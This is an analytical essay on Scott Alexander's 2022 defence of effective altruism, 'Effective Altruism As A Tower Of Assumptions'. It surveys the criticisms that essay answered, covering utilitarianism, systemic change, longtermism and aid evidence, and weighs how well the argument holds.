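# Scott Alexander's "Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions" and the debate it answered

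## What was being said against effective altruism in the summer of 2022?

Alexander's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* is a short blog essay defending effective altruism (EA). EA is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources and the movement built around it. Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He had supported EA for years, and he published the essay in late August 2022, after a summer of unusually heavy criticism of the movement. He argues that someone who rejects EA's more speculative conclusions still has to answer its basic demand about giving.

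### From the drowning child to AI risk

Effective altruism's basic demand goes back to a thought experiment in Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which he wrote in response to famine in Bengal. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will spoil the passer-by's clothes, but almost everyone agrees that this is no excuse for walking on. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so a person who could save a faraway child for a modest sum seems obliged to give it. Effective altruists call this thought experiment the Drowning Child.

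Singer's argument is that people should give, but it doesn't specify where, and several organisations were founded to fill that gap. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates what it costs to save or improve a life and directs donations accordingly. In his essay, Alexander cites an estimate of $5,000 per life saved, which he calls controversial. Giving What We Can, which began in Oxford in 2009, promotes a pledge to give 10% of one's income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) explains that it studies which careers do the most good and takes its name from the length of an average career.

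A donor who has decided that distance doesn't matter may start to wonder whether species or time should. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities on EA lines, estimates that 3,400 farm animals die for every dog or cat that a shelter puts down, yet farm animals get a small fraction of the donations. Longtermism is the view that we should do much more to protect future generations, and strong longtermism makes this the key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. They often compare a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. Survivors of the first might rebuild over some thousands of years, but the second would also prevent all future lives. Longtermists rank advanced AI high among existential risks, partly because so few people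 were working on it.

### Money, a book and a prize for critics

By 2022 the movement had become rich. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA and now called Coefficient Giving, was recommending grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had become a second major funder, and most of EA's core institutions came to rely on him, according to Mounk's *The Problem with Effective Altruism*. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and he turned out to be a fraud. In September 2022, a pseudonymous writer quoted in Carmichael's *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023) had warned that relying on a few very wealthy donors created conflicts of interest that the community did not seem to recognise.

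On August 16, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, published *What We Owe The Future*, a book-length case for longtermism. In the week before, The New Yorker profiled him, Time ran a cover story on the movement, and he appeared on Ezra Klein's and Tyler Cowen's podcasts. Alexander reviewed the book the same month. Many readers therefore first encountered EA through its concern for the far future rather than through malaria nets.

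The movement was also paying for criticism. On 1 June, Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) posted *Announcing a contest* on the Effective Altruism Forum, EA's main discussion site, offering $100,000 in prizes for work that engaged critically with EA's theory or practice. The next day, the physicist Nielsen (2022) released long notes on why he was not an effective altruist, and essays kept coming until entries closed on 1 September.

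### The novelty problem

Alexander's essay quotes only one critic, the Marxist blogger Freddie deBoer. Readers were sharing deBoer's post, *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem*, on the Forum by 10 August. It begins from the usual definition of EA as doing good well. He thinks this is a worthy project but an absurd way to define a movement, because every moral philosophy and religion has had the same aim. Buddhists, for example, have long discussed people who follow the teachings to the letter and still go wrong.

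If EA's aim is widely shared, deBoer thinks the movement must be set apart by its particular opinions about what works and what matters. He calls EA a set of positions on substance "masquerading as a set of positions on process". He likes some of those positions, and credits effective altruists with teaching him a good deal about the failings of nonprofits. But he finds the sound ideas too obvious to belong to any movement, and the distinctive ones mad. He reports that within ten minutes of first searching for the term, he was reading an argument for exterminating all predators to spare their prey. He also thinks that if newcomers keep landing on the debate over whether insects are sentient, the moral system they have found is immature.

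His explanation is that people in EA circles win attention by being surprising, like a party guest who gives an opinion about a band and watches to see whose mind it has blown. This incentive produces extreme proposals, and members who don't share them are reluctant to police those who do. Everyone argues about tax, abortion and energy policy because they matter, and that makes them dull. He asks whether effective altruists would still be so happy in the movement if the best way to help turned out to be hiring bureaucrats and filing paperwork.

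Alexander replied in the comments that GiveWell directs about $500 million a year, mostly to deworming, malaria nets and cash grants for poor Africans. He guessed that people had spent less than $500,000 in total on researching or discussing the eradication of carnivores, and as far as he knew nobody had spent anything on actually eradicating them. He argued that EA does ninety-nine boring things and one crazy thing, and that deBoer had overlooked the boring ones because they are boring.

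The second figure is a guess, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, killing predators would not be typical of what EA does. Alexander's comparison was already generous to deBoer, since it set a single year of GiveWell's money against all the carnivore spending in history. deBoer had partly conceded the point, admitting that he could no longer find the article and that readers might accuse him of choosing an extreme example. The spending figures are a weaker answer to his complaint about incentives, because that complaint concerns what people in the movement talk about and admire, and a budget is weak evidence of that.

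Alexander also disputed that the aim is banal. He suggested that effective altruists differ from ordinary people in holding "something like utilitarianism", the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Some such view is needed to make full sense of doing the *most* good, or of asking a donor why the money went to a college when it could have bought malaria nets. This is a fair answer to deBoer, but another critic objected to the movement because of this utilitarian strain.

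### Utilitarianism, systemic change and the far future

Much of Alexander's essay consists of questions from imagined objectors. One raises exotic scenarios in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer, one calls charity a distraction from systemic change, and one calls longtermism an excuse to avoid helping people today. Erik Hoel, Alice Crary and Phil Torres (who now publishes as Émile P. Torres) had each argued a version of one of these at length. The essay names none of them, so the connection rests only on the similarity of the arguments.

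Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, entered *Why I am not an effective altruist* (2022) in the criticism contest, and it appeared on the Forum around the day MacAskill's book came out. He calls utilitarianism a poison. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He argues that the same arithmetic would justify a surgeon who murders a stranger in an alley and uses the organs to save five patients. He sees a similar problem with the Drowning Child. If money should move from the local opera to Bengal because five dollars does more good there, then the homeless shelter's money should move too, and there is no reason to keep a nature reserve that could hold farms and apartment blocks. Hoel calls this "utilitarian arbitrage" and thinks it ends in the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's result that some views rank a huge population with lives barely worth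 living above a smaller, very happy one.

Hoel thinks the root error is assuming that all goods and evils can be measured on one scale. He denies that any number of hiccups could be as bad as a girl being eaten by sharks. In his view, effective altruists must either accept the repellent conclusions that follow from this assumption or add rules to avoid them, and with enough rules they are left with advice that nobody could reject. He and deBoer both conclude that EA's distinctive ideas are repellent and the rest is empty. Yet Hoel also believes that effective altruists do a lot of good, and he agrees with them about AI safety and animal suffering.

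Hoel's slide from Singer's drowning child to Parfit's result skips a premise, that creating new people with decent lives is a good of the same kind as saving people. The child in the pond already exists, so a donor could accept Singer's argument and reject that premise. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who replied to Hoel in *Puzzles for Everyone*, doubts that rejecting it would help much, since neutrality about creating happy lives leads to puzzles of its own. His main point is that Hoel blames utilitarianism for difficulties that face any systematic view. One example, which *Puzzles for Some* takes up in answer to Chappell, comes from a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. A woman with one year to live may swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999, then swap that for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile,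 but after 1,000 of them her chance of living at all is about 37%, and after 50,000 it is less than one in 10²¹. She must either refuse a tiny extra risk for an enormous gain at some point, keep swapping until she is almost certain to die, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. She is thinking only of herself, so she faces this problem even if she is not a utilitarian. *Puzzles for Some* counters that such cases trouble only people who want a very formal theory of morality and action.

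Unlike the points above, another reply on the Forum addressed Hoel's charge of emptiness. It pointed out that at most a couple of per cent of American philanthropy goes to evidence-backed global health. That share should be much larger if the diluted version of EA were as uncontroversial in practice as it sounds.

Crary, a philosopher, had published *Against 'Effective Altruism'* in Radical Philosophy in 2021. She sets out what she calls the institutional critique, which holds that effective altruists favour simple interventions with measurable short-term results and neglect coordinated efforts to change the structures that cause suffering. Her example is that six of the eight farmed-animal groups on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommended list for 2019 mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Crary fears that such work may strengthen that system. She also objects to "earning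 to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate more, because it leaves unexamined the economy that makes some people rich enough to be donors.

Crary reports the standard reply from effective altruists. Jeff Sebo and Singer, among others, accept that some EA programmes relied too much on what is easy to measure, but say the remedy is to apply EA's principles better, since one can weigh the consequences of collective action like any others. Crary thinks this fails because, on her view, values are part of the social world and only an engaged, non-neutral observer can recognise them, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge what does the "most good". This is a serious position in moral philosophy, but it gives a donor little guidance on choosing between two charities. She is more cautious about practice than her title suggests, and allows that welfare reforms can lessen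 the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of factory farming. A later Forum post, *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, adds that effective altruists did fund systemic work, including criminal justice reform, and dropped that cause when they judged it less effective than the alternatives.

Torres attacked longtermism in two magazine essays in 2021, in Aeon and Current Affairs, and again in August 2022. Torres argued that longtermists go well beyond caring about future generations, because they treat the loss of humanity's "potential" as a harm in its own right and so learn to see any disaster short of extinction, including climate change, as minor. Torres relied heavily on quotations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a catastrophe that humanity survives as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Beckstead had written in his doctoral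 thesis that saving a life in a rich country might plausibly do more for later generations than saving one in a poor country.

Defenders replied that Torres had cut the quotations short. In his next sentence, Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both kinds of catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Beckstead's remark assumed that all else was equal, but money goes further in poor countries. At the time, he was giving thousands of dollars to global poverty charities on a graduate student's income of about $20,000. These replies defend the two men against the charge of callousness more convincingly than they defend the theory. Under Beckstead's reasoning, whose life it is more important to save does depend on effects on the far future. The defenders also agree that longtermists put less money into climate change than into AI safety or biosecurity. They say this is because climate change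 already gets far more money from others.

### Which criticism does the movement want?

Hoel also objected to the contest itself. Its organisers asked for specific, realistic suggestions, and he feared that this would bring in trivial criticisms and spare the utilitarian core, which he thought rotten. He suggested, admitting that it might sound glib, that the movement should keep diluting the poison until everyone could drink it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar objection to the contest in July. His *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022) lists 21 assumptions that he believes the organisers took for granted, among them utilitarianism, quantification and the value of recruiting others to the movement. He rejects 13 of them and thinks EA overdoes another four. He goes through the rules phrase by phrase and concludes that entrants were invited to question EA's tactics, and to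 some extent its strategy, but not the framework behind them. The request for constructive criticism bothers him most, because telling people "don't bring me a problem without a solution" is a familiar way of keeping problems hidden.

Alexander took the opposite view the same month, in a post called "Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism". He distinguishes *specific* criticism, which says that a particular decision was wrong, from *paradigmatic* criticism, which challenges a field's whole way of thinking, and argues that institutions find the specific kind far harder to take. His example is his own profession, psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association fills its annual meeting with sessions on racism and social injustice in the field, and psychiatrists readily accept the criticism. But he says the same people get offended when asked why they prescribe s-ketamine for depression instead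 of the older racemic form, because the question implies that they personally are failing patients.

Alexander sees the same pattern in EA. One Forum post had accused effective altruists of being too individualist and too attached to objectivity. He could have predicted its conclusion, no specific person stood to lose by it, and it was hard to say what anyone should do next. Another post argued that Open Philanthropy had kept funding criminal justice reform long after it should have noticed that its other programmes did more good. That post upset people, and they disputed its arithmetic. He thinks that if EA does need a new paradigm, it will come from an accumulation of complaints like the second one, much as a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury counted against Newton's theory of gravity.

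Alexander's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and readers pushed back in comments he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022). A reviewer with training in development economics explained that general critiques of aid often sum up specific failures that specialists already know, and that outsiders hear only the summary. Alexander fully agreed. Mowshowitz answered that the psychiatrists were performing, and that anyone who seriously questioned psychiatry at such a meeting would get funny looks and be ignored. Another reader compared the contest to the Catholic Church inviting essays on its sins and having cardinals judge them by the teachings of Jesus. Alexander replied with the example of a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key. If someone tells him that there is no God, he may fairly say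 that he wanted a different kind of criticism, provided he has thought that question through at some point.

Mowshowitz's entry, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, won a minor prize. He later doubted that it had changed any minds, but a reader objected that it had aged very well, since the contest had done nothing to avert the FTX disaster. The pastor's answer only works for people who have accepted the terms of the invitation. deBoer and Crary had not entered the contest, and in August Alexander would instead ask critics like them what they themselves were giving.

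## What does the essay argue, and does the argument hold?

*Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* opens with extracts from another essay that Alexander says his friends won't let him post. That essay would teach readers to answer common criticisms of effective altruism in their heads, but not in real life. Alexander asks an imagined critic who disapproves of donations to "weird sci-fi charities" whether they give 10% of their income to normal ones. To a critic who calls longtermism an excuse to avoid helping people today, he replies, "Are you helping people today?" He answers the objection about systemic change the same way. If someone raises exotic cases where utilitarianism goes wrong, he asks whether they are giving to the poor people who aren't in those cases.

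Alexander grants that many critics can answer yes, and he has no problem with them. He is suspicious of the rest, whom he compares to an atheist telling a Christian that the whole religion is stupid because the New International Version, a popular English Bible, contains bad mistranslations. The Christian could use another translation, or keep worshipping Jesus while accepting that some passages may mean something different. These answers are so obvious that the Christian may wonder why the atheist didn't think of them, and whether the atheist's real objection is something else.

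Alexander treats the Drowning Child thought experiment as the core of effective altruism. The world is full of suffering, and money can relieve more of it than most people think. People who tried to give all their time and money to others would go crazy, but those who help only when they feel like it will probably forget. He therefore suggests committing in advance to some share of both between 0% and 100%, traditionally 10%, and then asking how to do the most good with it. He calls everything else commentary, including the institutions, the research on malaria and the scenarios about AI.

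Alexander pictures the beliefs behind effective altruism as a tower. Rejecting the foundation would bring down the whole tower, but rejecting the top floor leaves the lower floors standing. He argues that someone who says "I think AI risk is stupid, so I'm against effective altruism" may be right on both points, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

deBoer's complaint about exterminating predators gives him an example. If killing predators is mad, the reader can go down a floor and spend 10% on ordinary animal causes such as ending factory farming. A reader who finds animal welfare wacky too can give the 10% to poor people in developing countries. Anyone who thinks that 10% is the wrong number, or that help should go to people closer to home, can go lower still and give some amount of time or money to the poor of their own country. They should do it in a systematic and considered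 way, which rules out handing over spare change because of an advertisement at the supermarket. If a critic isn't doing even this, Alexander concludes, their quarrel is with whatever stops them, and the culture around Open Philanthropy is a side issue.

This argument combines three claims, any of which could be right while the others are wrong. The first is the logical point that refuting an upper floor of the tower doesn't refute a lower one. The second is a suspicion that critics who don't give aren't stating their real objection. The third is a judgement that each person's duty to give matters more than the movement's reputation.

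### What falls with the top floor

The logical point is sound. Concern about AI depends on premises that the case for malaria nets doesn't, such as that AI could cause a catastrophe and that donations can make one less likely. Rejecting those premises gives no reason to doubt that nets save children.

Someone who earns $60,000 a year and thinks AI safety is a waste of money could still give a tenth of their income, or $6,000, to other charities. At the essay's figure of $5,000 per life, that would save about 1.2 lives a year, even if they are right about AI. GiveWell's current estimates are similar. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four programmes and gives the average cost per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to each in 2022–2024. The last column divides $6,000 by that cost.

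| Programme | Cost of the basic service | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | 1.7 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 1.5 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $146 per infant | $4,500 | 1.3 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 1.1 |

A net is cheap, but most people who sleep under one would have survived without it. These figures imply that it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death. GiveWell (2017) warns against advertising that ignores this. Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 net could save a life and that $100 would save ten. On GiveWell's present estimate, $100 spent on nets saves about one fiftieth of a life. Even so, someone who gave $6,000 a year for 40 years would save between 44 and 69 people.

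The logical point holds only when an upper floor needs extra premises of its own. Some critics argue that the lower floors lead to the upper ones without extra premises, and in that case a repellent conclusion counts against the principle that produced it. Hoel's attack on utilitarianism has this form. The Bible comparison doesn't address arguments like his, because a mistranslation isn't a consequence of believing in Jesus. To answer Hoel, Alexander needs a lower floor that doesn't depend on utilitarianism, and he probably has one. A person can give a tenth of their income to the charity that will save the most lives with it without believing that it is acceptable for a surgeon to murder a stranger for the organs.

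The floors also don't rest on one another as neatly as the image suggests. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on opposing factory farming, and a donor can care about chickens while believing that charity to humans should stay local. The floors are more like separate rooms on one foundation, which helps Alexander's argument because rejecting one does even less damage to the others.

### What a critic's own giving shows

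A commenter who defended the essay made the suspicion about motives explicit. The commenter argued that people who call AI risk silly, but give nothing significant to a charity they prefer, show by their behaviour that they disagree with much more basic assumptions of EA. The commenter thought these people were being dishonest, either with themselves or with everyone else.

This inference from what people do to what they believe is too quick. As another commenter replied, lots of people believe things and don't follow through. Someone may accept every step of Singer's argument and still spend the money on a holiday out of weakness of will, and their stated reason for doubting AI risk may be their real one. Others may have no view about their own duties and just want to know whether a large amount of charitable money is being wasted.

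A critic's motive also has no bearing on whether the criticism is true. If two people publish the same argument against funding AI safety, and one gives away a tenth of her income while the other gives nothing, the argument is equally good in both cases. Alexander allows that the non-giver may have "an interesting intellectual point", but his questions don't answer that point. They are more useful when readers ask them of themselves, which is close to the advice in the title of the unposted essay.

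### Whose duty, and whose reputation?

Near the end, the imagined critic sets personal obligations aside and says it is important to call out the harm EA does as a movement. Alexander replies that, setting the movement aside, it is important to ask whether the critic should be giving 10% of their income to the poorest people in the world. He enjoys arguing about which people and institutions should gain or lose status, but he thinks those arguments are less important than the question of how we should live.

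Whether Alexander is right depends on how much influence the reader has over other people's giving. The person on $60,000 fully controls the $6,000 but has little influence over a large foundation, so for them the personal question should come first. But if a well-placed critic persuades a funder to move $1 million from a useless programme to a good one, she has redirected as much money as 167 people who each give $6,000 a year. Judged by how much good it does, her criticism matters a great deal, even if she gives nothing herself.

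### Is the Drowning Child a firm foundation?

Alexander concedes that the tower would fall if its foundation did, and some readers attacked the foundation. One commenter denied that anybody has a duty to save the child in the pond. In this view, rescue is very good, and others may criticise a person who walks past. But if rescue were a duty, we would also have a duty to save millions of other people, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The last step fails, because a person who can't save everyone may still be able to save one. Alexander's version also avoids the problem by asking for only a limited share.

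Wei Dai's *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022) responded to the essay with a subtler objection. Dai, a computer engineer, had once written a post called "Shut Up and Divide?" in answer to "shut up and multiply", a slogan of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Singer starts with how much we care about one child in front of us and asks us to extend that concern to everyone in similar danger. Dai thinks we could equally start with how little most of us feel about millions of distant strangers. If we divided that small amount of concern among all of them, we would have to care less about the strangers we meet in order to be consistent.

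One reader replied that human concern evolved in groups of a few hundred, so we should trust it at that scale and extend it to larger ones. Another objected that our love of sweet food also evolved in different conditions, and the same reasoning would have us extend it to unlimited corn syrup. A third reader gave a better answer. This reader often doesn't want to help strangers but does *want to want to*, and has no matching wish to become more indifferent. Dai then imagined a machine that could rewire the emotions of 100 random people, and doubted that most would choose to care much more about humanity. The reader arguing with Dai was confident that almost nobody would choose to care less. Dai was recommending uncertainty, not indifference. If people do want to become more caring and not less, that gives them a reason to move in Singer's direction, but it gives no reason to someone who lacks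 the wish.

In *More Drowning Children*, from early 2025, Alexander returns to the thought experiment and tests the usual reasons for treating the child in the pond differently from children overseas. Distance seems not to matter, because a surgeon who is remotely controlling a surgical robot in China and sees a student there start to choke should obviously use the robot to help. Another explanation is that people become responsible for a problem only by getting involved with it. To test this, Alexander imagines a cabin on a river that carries a drowning child past every hour. An owner who hates the situation could spend $525 on moving the cabin out of earshot or on curing a stranger's disease. Moving the cabin saves nobody, so Alexander concludes that a rule favouring the move is about looking good.

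His own answer borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. He imagines people making an agreement before birth, when none of them knows whether they will be rich or poor. They would all agree to pay a modest amount into a common pot for people in terrible situations, and that whoever is nearest should deal with emergencies such as a drowning child. No such pot exists, because hardly anyone has kept the agreement. Alexander therefore calls it "virtuous, but not obligatory" to give as though the agreement still held.

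That position is much softer than the 2022 essay, where Alexander called giving a question of moral obligation and asked critics who didn't give 10% why not. If giving is virtuous but optional, a critic can answer that they chose not to give and broke no duty. The lower floors of the tower are still good advice, but they put less pressure on the critic, and Alexander's suspicion that people criticise EA to escape a duty becomes harder to sustain.

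### Why 10%?

A commenter on Alexander's blog objected that the only reason to choose 10% over 1% or 50% is that somebody finds it reasonable, which makes it hard to argue with a person who finds 1% reasonable. Singer's own principle has no such ceiling. Neri quotes it in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds* as holding that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance". For most people in rich countries, that would mean giving far more than a tenth.

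Alexander never claims to have derived the 10% figure. He calls it traditional, and the lowest floor of his tower lets readers choose another. His February 2025 post *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow To The Best Possible Alternative* suggested anything from 1% to 10%. At $5,000 per life, the person earning $60,000 who gave 1% would give $600 a year and save a life about every eight years. A fixed figure can be useful even if a different one would have worked as well. One commenter, who had been through a guilt-ridden religious phase, valued a threshold because scrupulous people then know when they may stop.

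The objection weakens Alexander's questions more than his foundation. If 10% is only a convention, someone who gives 4% has accepted the basic idea but still has to answer no when he asks whether they give 10%. The questions also fit some people's lives badly. A commenter mentioned women in poor parts of the United States who look after their neighbours' children without pay. They do a lot for others, but a tenth of their income would be very little money. Alexander can still include them on the lowest floor of his tower, which counts time as well as money.

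### Does the money do what donors expect?

Another commenter complained that the essay underplays effectiveness. Religious people have tithed for centuries, but the commenter had never met the idea of a duty to find out where a donation would do the *most* good. Alexander does include this idea in his core, and the essay ends with it. When the imagined critic finally gives in and starts donating 10%, Alexander replies, "You should donate more effectively." But the requirement weakens on the lower floors of the tower. By the lowest, the donor only has to be systematic and considered, and can ignore the large differences between causes, which are the reason $6,000 can save more than one life a year.

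If effectiveness is central, the argument also depends on evidence that aid works. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked this evidence in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", published by Wired in 2024. GiveWell's analysis of a vaccination charity mentions a robber who killed two people and abducted two children while going after the charity's cash. Wenar objected that GiveWell leaves such deaths out of its calculations and shows only lives saved on its front page. He also raised the possible harm from people fishing with malaria nets. He compared aid to a drug with known side effects and wanted donors to admit the harms and answer to the people they affect, but he didn't conclude that aid fails.

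Wenar's demand for candour is reasonable, but only large harms would change what a donor should do. At $4,500 per life, $1 million spent on vaccine incentives prevents about 220 deaths, so the programme would have to do damage on that scale before giving nothing became the better choice. Researchers in the main net trials compared death rates between places that received nets and places that didn't. Nets that people used for fishing had therefore already lowered the estimated benefit, although any damage to fish stocks would be an additional harm. GiveWell also points out that Dambisa Moyo, whose *Dead Aid* is among the best-known attacks on aid, explicitly limited her case to aid that goes to governments.

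Benjamin Ross Hoffman, who once worked at GiveWell, had made a different complaint before Alexander's essay appeared. *Effective Altruism is not a no-brainer* argues that effective altruists are more confident than their evidence allows. Hoffman's main example is deworming, then a leading cause. There was good evidence that the pills kill worms, but only two controlled trials had found effects on schooling. Both took place in neighbouring areas at a time of unusually high infection, and only one measured what donors cared about most, higher income in later life. Hoffman read GiveWell's spreadsheet as implying a 70% chance that this result was wrong and, if it was right, a 70% chance that it wouldn't apply elsewhere, which leaves a 9% chance that the benefit is real and general. GiveWell had published its doubts, but Hoffman complained that its admirers ignored them. He still thought deworming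 was worth funding.

None of GiveWell's four current top charities runs a deworming programme, and GiveWell rates the evidence for three of them as exceptionally strong and for the fourth, vitamin A supplementation, as very strong. Hoffman's criticism therefore applies less directly to someone who follows GiveWell's advice today. But he also argues that the force of the Drowning Child depends on the contrast between a tiny sacrifice and a life. Singer used to tell students that the price of a CD or a night out could save someone. In *drowning children are rare*, from 2019, Hoffman notes that Singer no longer consistently endorses such low figures. At $5,000 per life, the person on $60,000 gives up a month's gross pay to save one child, which is much more than the cost of a muddy suit. If the true cost per life were ten times higher, giving $6,000 a year would save a life about every eight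 years. Most people would still think that worth doing, but fewer would say that refusing is like walking past the pond.

An objection to EA's method could apply to several floors at once. Crary (2024) argues that effective altruists use "reason" and "evidence" in a much more technical sense than the ordinary one, to mean randomised trials and the measures of welfare economics. She adds that aid experts knew long before EA that a successful trial doesn't guarantee success in real life. If the method were unsound, a donor who moved down a floor but still used it would face the same objection. Her point about trials mainly affects global health, though, since nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing human extinction. A more general objection to ranking causes by estimated good per dollar would apply to every floor where donors make that comparison, but not to the lowest, where Alexander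 asks only that people give regularly and think about where the money goes.

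## Does the argument defend the movement, or only the idea of giving well?

Alexander himself raised the objection that his argument defends only the idea of giving well. Near the end of *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, an imagined critic accuses him of a "sneaky equivocation" between effective altruism, which is a specific and flawed community, and altruism in general. The critic says this lets him deflect any criticism of the community. Alexander replies, "You caught me," and asks again whether the critic gives 10% of their income to the poorest people in the world.

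The reply is a joke, but it also concedes the point. A critic who gave a tenth of her income to malaria charities would be doing everything Alexander asks in the essay, even if she found effective altruists insufferable, distrusted MacAskill and disapproved of Open Philanthropy's grants.

Just before this exchange, the critic complains that EA no longer emphasises the 10% pledge and now tells people to look for altruistic careers. Alexander asks whether the critic is pursuing one. The critic says the careers on EA's list are stupid, and Alexander goes back to asking about donations. That question still works as a challenge to the critic, but Alexander doesn't answer the complaint about what the movement does. If EA now emphasises the pledge less, defending the pledge defends less of EA than it used to.

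### Do malaria nets shield everything else?

In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. The name comes from a kind of medieval castle whose occupants lived in a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and fled to a cramped tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term, and Alexander popularized it on his earlier blog.

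The charge against EA could be true even if nobody lied. Suppose somebody objects that an EA organisation paid £15 million for a manor house near Oxford, and a defender mentions the lives that EA saves with malaria nets. Nobody wants to argue against malaria nets, so the objection fades, although it had nothing to do with them. If this happens often enough, the nets' reputation protects spending that could never have earned such a reputation by itself. The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, calculated in 2024 that the price of the manor house could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. The real cost was lower because the owners could resell the house, and a defender who said so would be answering the objection itself.

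According to the same article, Alexander's "refrain" is to ask EA's critics how much good they are doing. The article ends with a woman the author knows who offered a lift to a man pushing his wheelchair along a dangerous highway, then drove him whenever he called, for years. She also spent years caring for a friend in a medical and financial crisis, and took in a young relative who needed a home. When the author asked why, she said she had never thought about it. She has no obvious place in Alexander's tower, because even its lowest floor is the view that people should help in a systematic, considered way. Alexander expects people who wait for a situation to come up to forget to help, but she waited and still helped. The author adds that very few people are like her, which is roughly Alexander's reason for recommending a fixed commitment.

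The New Atlantis also argues that EA can't stop at funding malaria nets. It separates "Normie EA", which rates charities, from "Weird EA", with its group houses and its hopes of purging human bias. It says the first leads to the second because Singer's rule against favouring nearby people gives no reason to stop at any point. It estimates that each hour of Elon Musk's work at Tesla and SpaceX has created $18 million in value, enough to save about one life per second at $5,500 per life. By Singer's logic, Musk should therefore leave the drowning child and go back to work. The article says moderates such as Alexander do stop, but only by borrowing moral ideas that EA dismisses as irrational.

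The Musk example counts growth in the value of companies as cash he could donate. A smaller figure would raise the same problem for anyone who applied Singer's rule to every hour of the day, but few people do. Someone can give a tenth of her income without regard to how far away the recipients are and spend the rest on her children and friends. She contradicts herself only if she also believes that impartiality should govern everything. The article explains well why EA attracts some people who want to apply impartiality to their whole lives, but it doesn't show that others must do the same.

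One defender of EA on the Forum proposed two tests for a motte-and-bailey. A speaker passes if they would be content for you to accept only the modest claim, and if their recommendations don't depend on the bold one. The 2022 essay passes both, because Alexander tells readers who dislike an upper floor to go down a level, and nothing he asks of them there depends on AI risk. A reader of the essay on Astral Codex Ten thought that critics were causing the confusion by equating EA with longtermism. But the essay passes because it doesn't try to justify the movement's record. Alexander did try to do that in November 2023, using malaria nets as evidence.

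### 200,000 lives

That month a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Two weeks later the board of OpenAI, which included people with ties to EA, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Alexander thought the public now knew EA only for these two events. In *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he listed what he believed the movement had achieved in about ten years. He wrote that it had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and persuaded farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. It had also founded the field of AI safety, and its members had donated a few hundred kidneys.

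The figure for lives saved comes from two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, estimated that it had prevented 185,000 deaths. Alexander credited these to EA because GiveWell supplied about $90 million of the foundation's roughly $100 million a year. He estimated that Malaria Consortium was preventing another 20,000 deaths a year with EA money, and rounded the sum to 200,000. He put the current rate at about 50,000 lives a year. For comparison, ending all American deaths from gun violence, AIDS and melanoma and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11 would save 44,000 people in a year.

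Alexander also answers critics who call the global health work a distraction from what effective altruists really care about. If they are right, he says, they should be doubly amazed that EA saved so many people as a sideline. He compares EA to the Democratic Party, a coalition whose support for gun control isn't a trick to win over opponents of abortion. He thinks the same few people care about malaria and human extinction because they choose causes by analysis and ignore the news, and he says he is proud of all of it.

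The comparison with a political party explains why the movement groups these causes together, and it makes deliberate deception seem less likely. But it doesn't make one cause's merits evidence for another's. A voter who opposes gun control has no reason to change her mind because the party is right about abortion. Likewise, a donor can praise the bed nets and still doubt the AI work.

Some of Alexander's readers took that position. One asked on Astral Codex Ten whether EA should split into one movement for effective charity and another for reducing existential risk, since so many people liked the first and disliked the second. Another liked malaria nets because it was easy to confirm that the money did good, and wondered whether EA's work on AI had made the danger better or worse. A third pointed out that people who fund risky long-term projects can spend their whole lives imagining that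 they are saving the world, because nobody will ever prove them wrong. This may lead them to choose glamorous projects over dull ones. But a reader in another Astral Codex Ten discussion noted that people who pay for climate research also put researchers ahead of people in need today, and hardly anyone calls that monstrous.

### Is the movement good by its own standards?

Some of the sharpest objections to the 2023 post came from inside the movement. Pablo (2023) shared it on the EA Forum, where the forecaster Eli Lifland replied that it showed EA had done some very good things, but not that EA had been good for the world overall. He argued that most of EA's leaders think existential risk matters more than global health. In a 2023 survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, 23 of 30 thought existential risk from AI should be a top priority.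 When asked for the biggest issue facing humanity, 13 chose AI risk and 7 chose global health.

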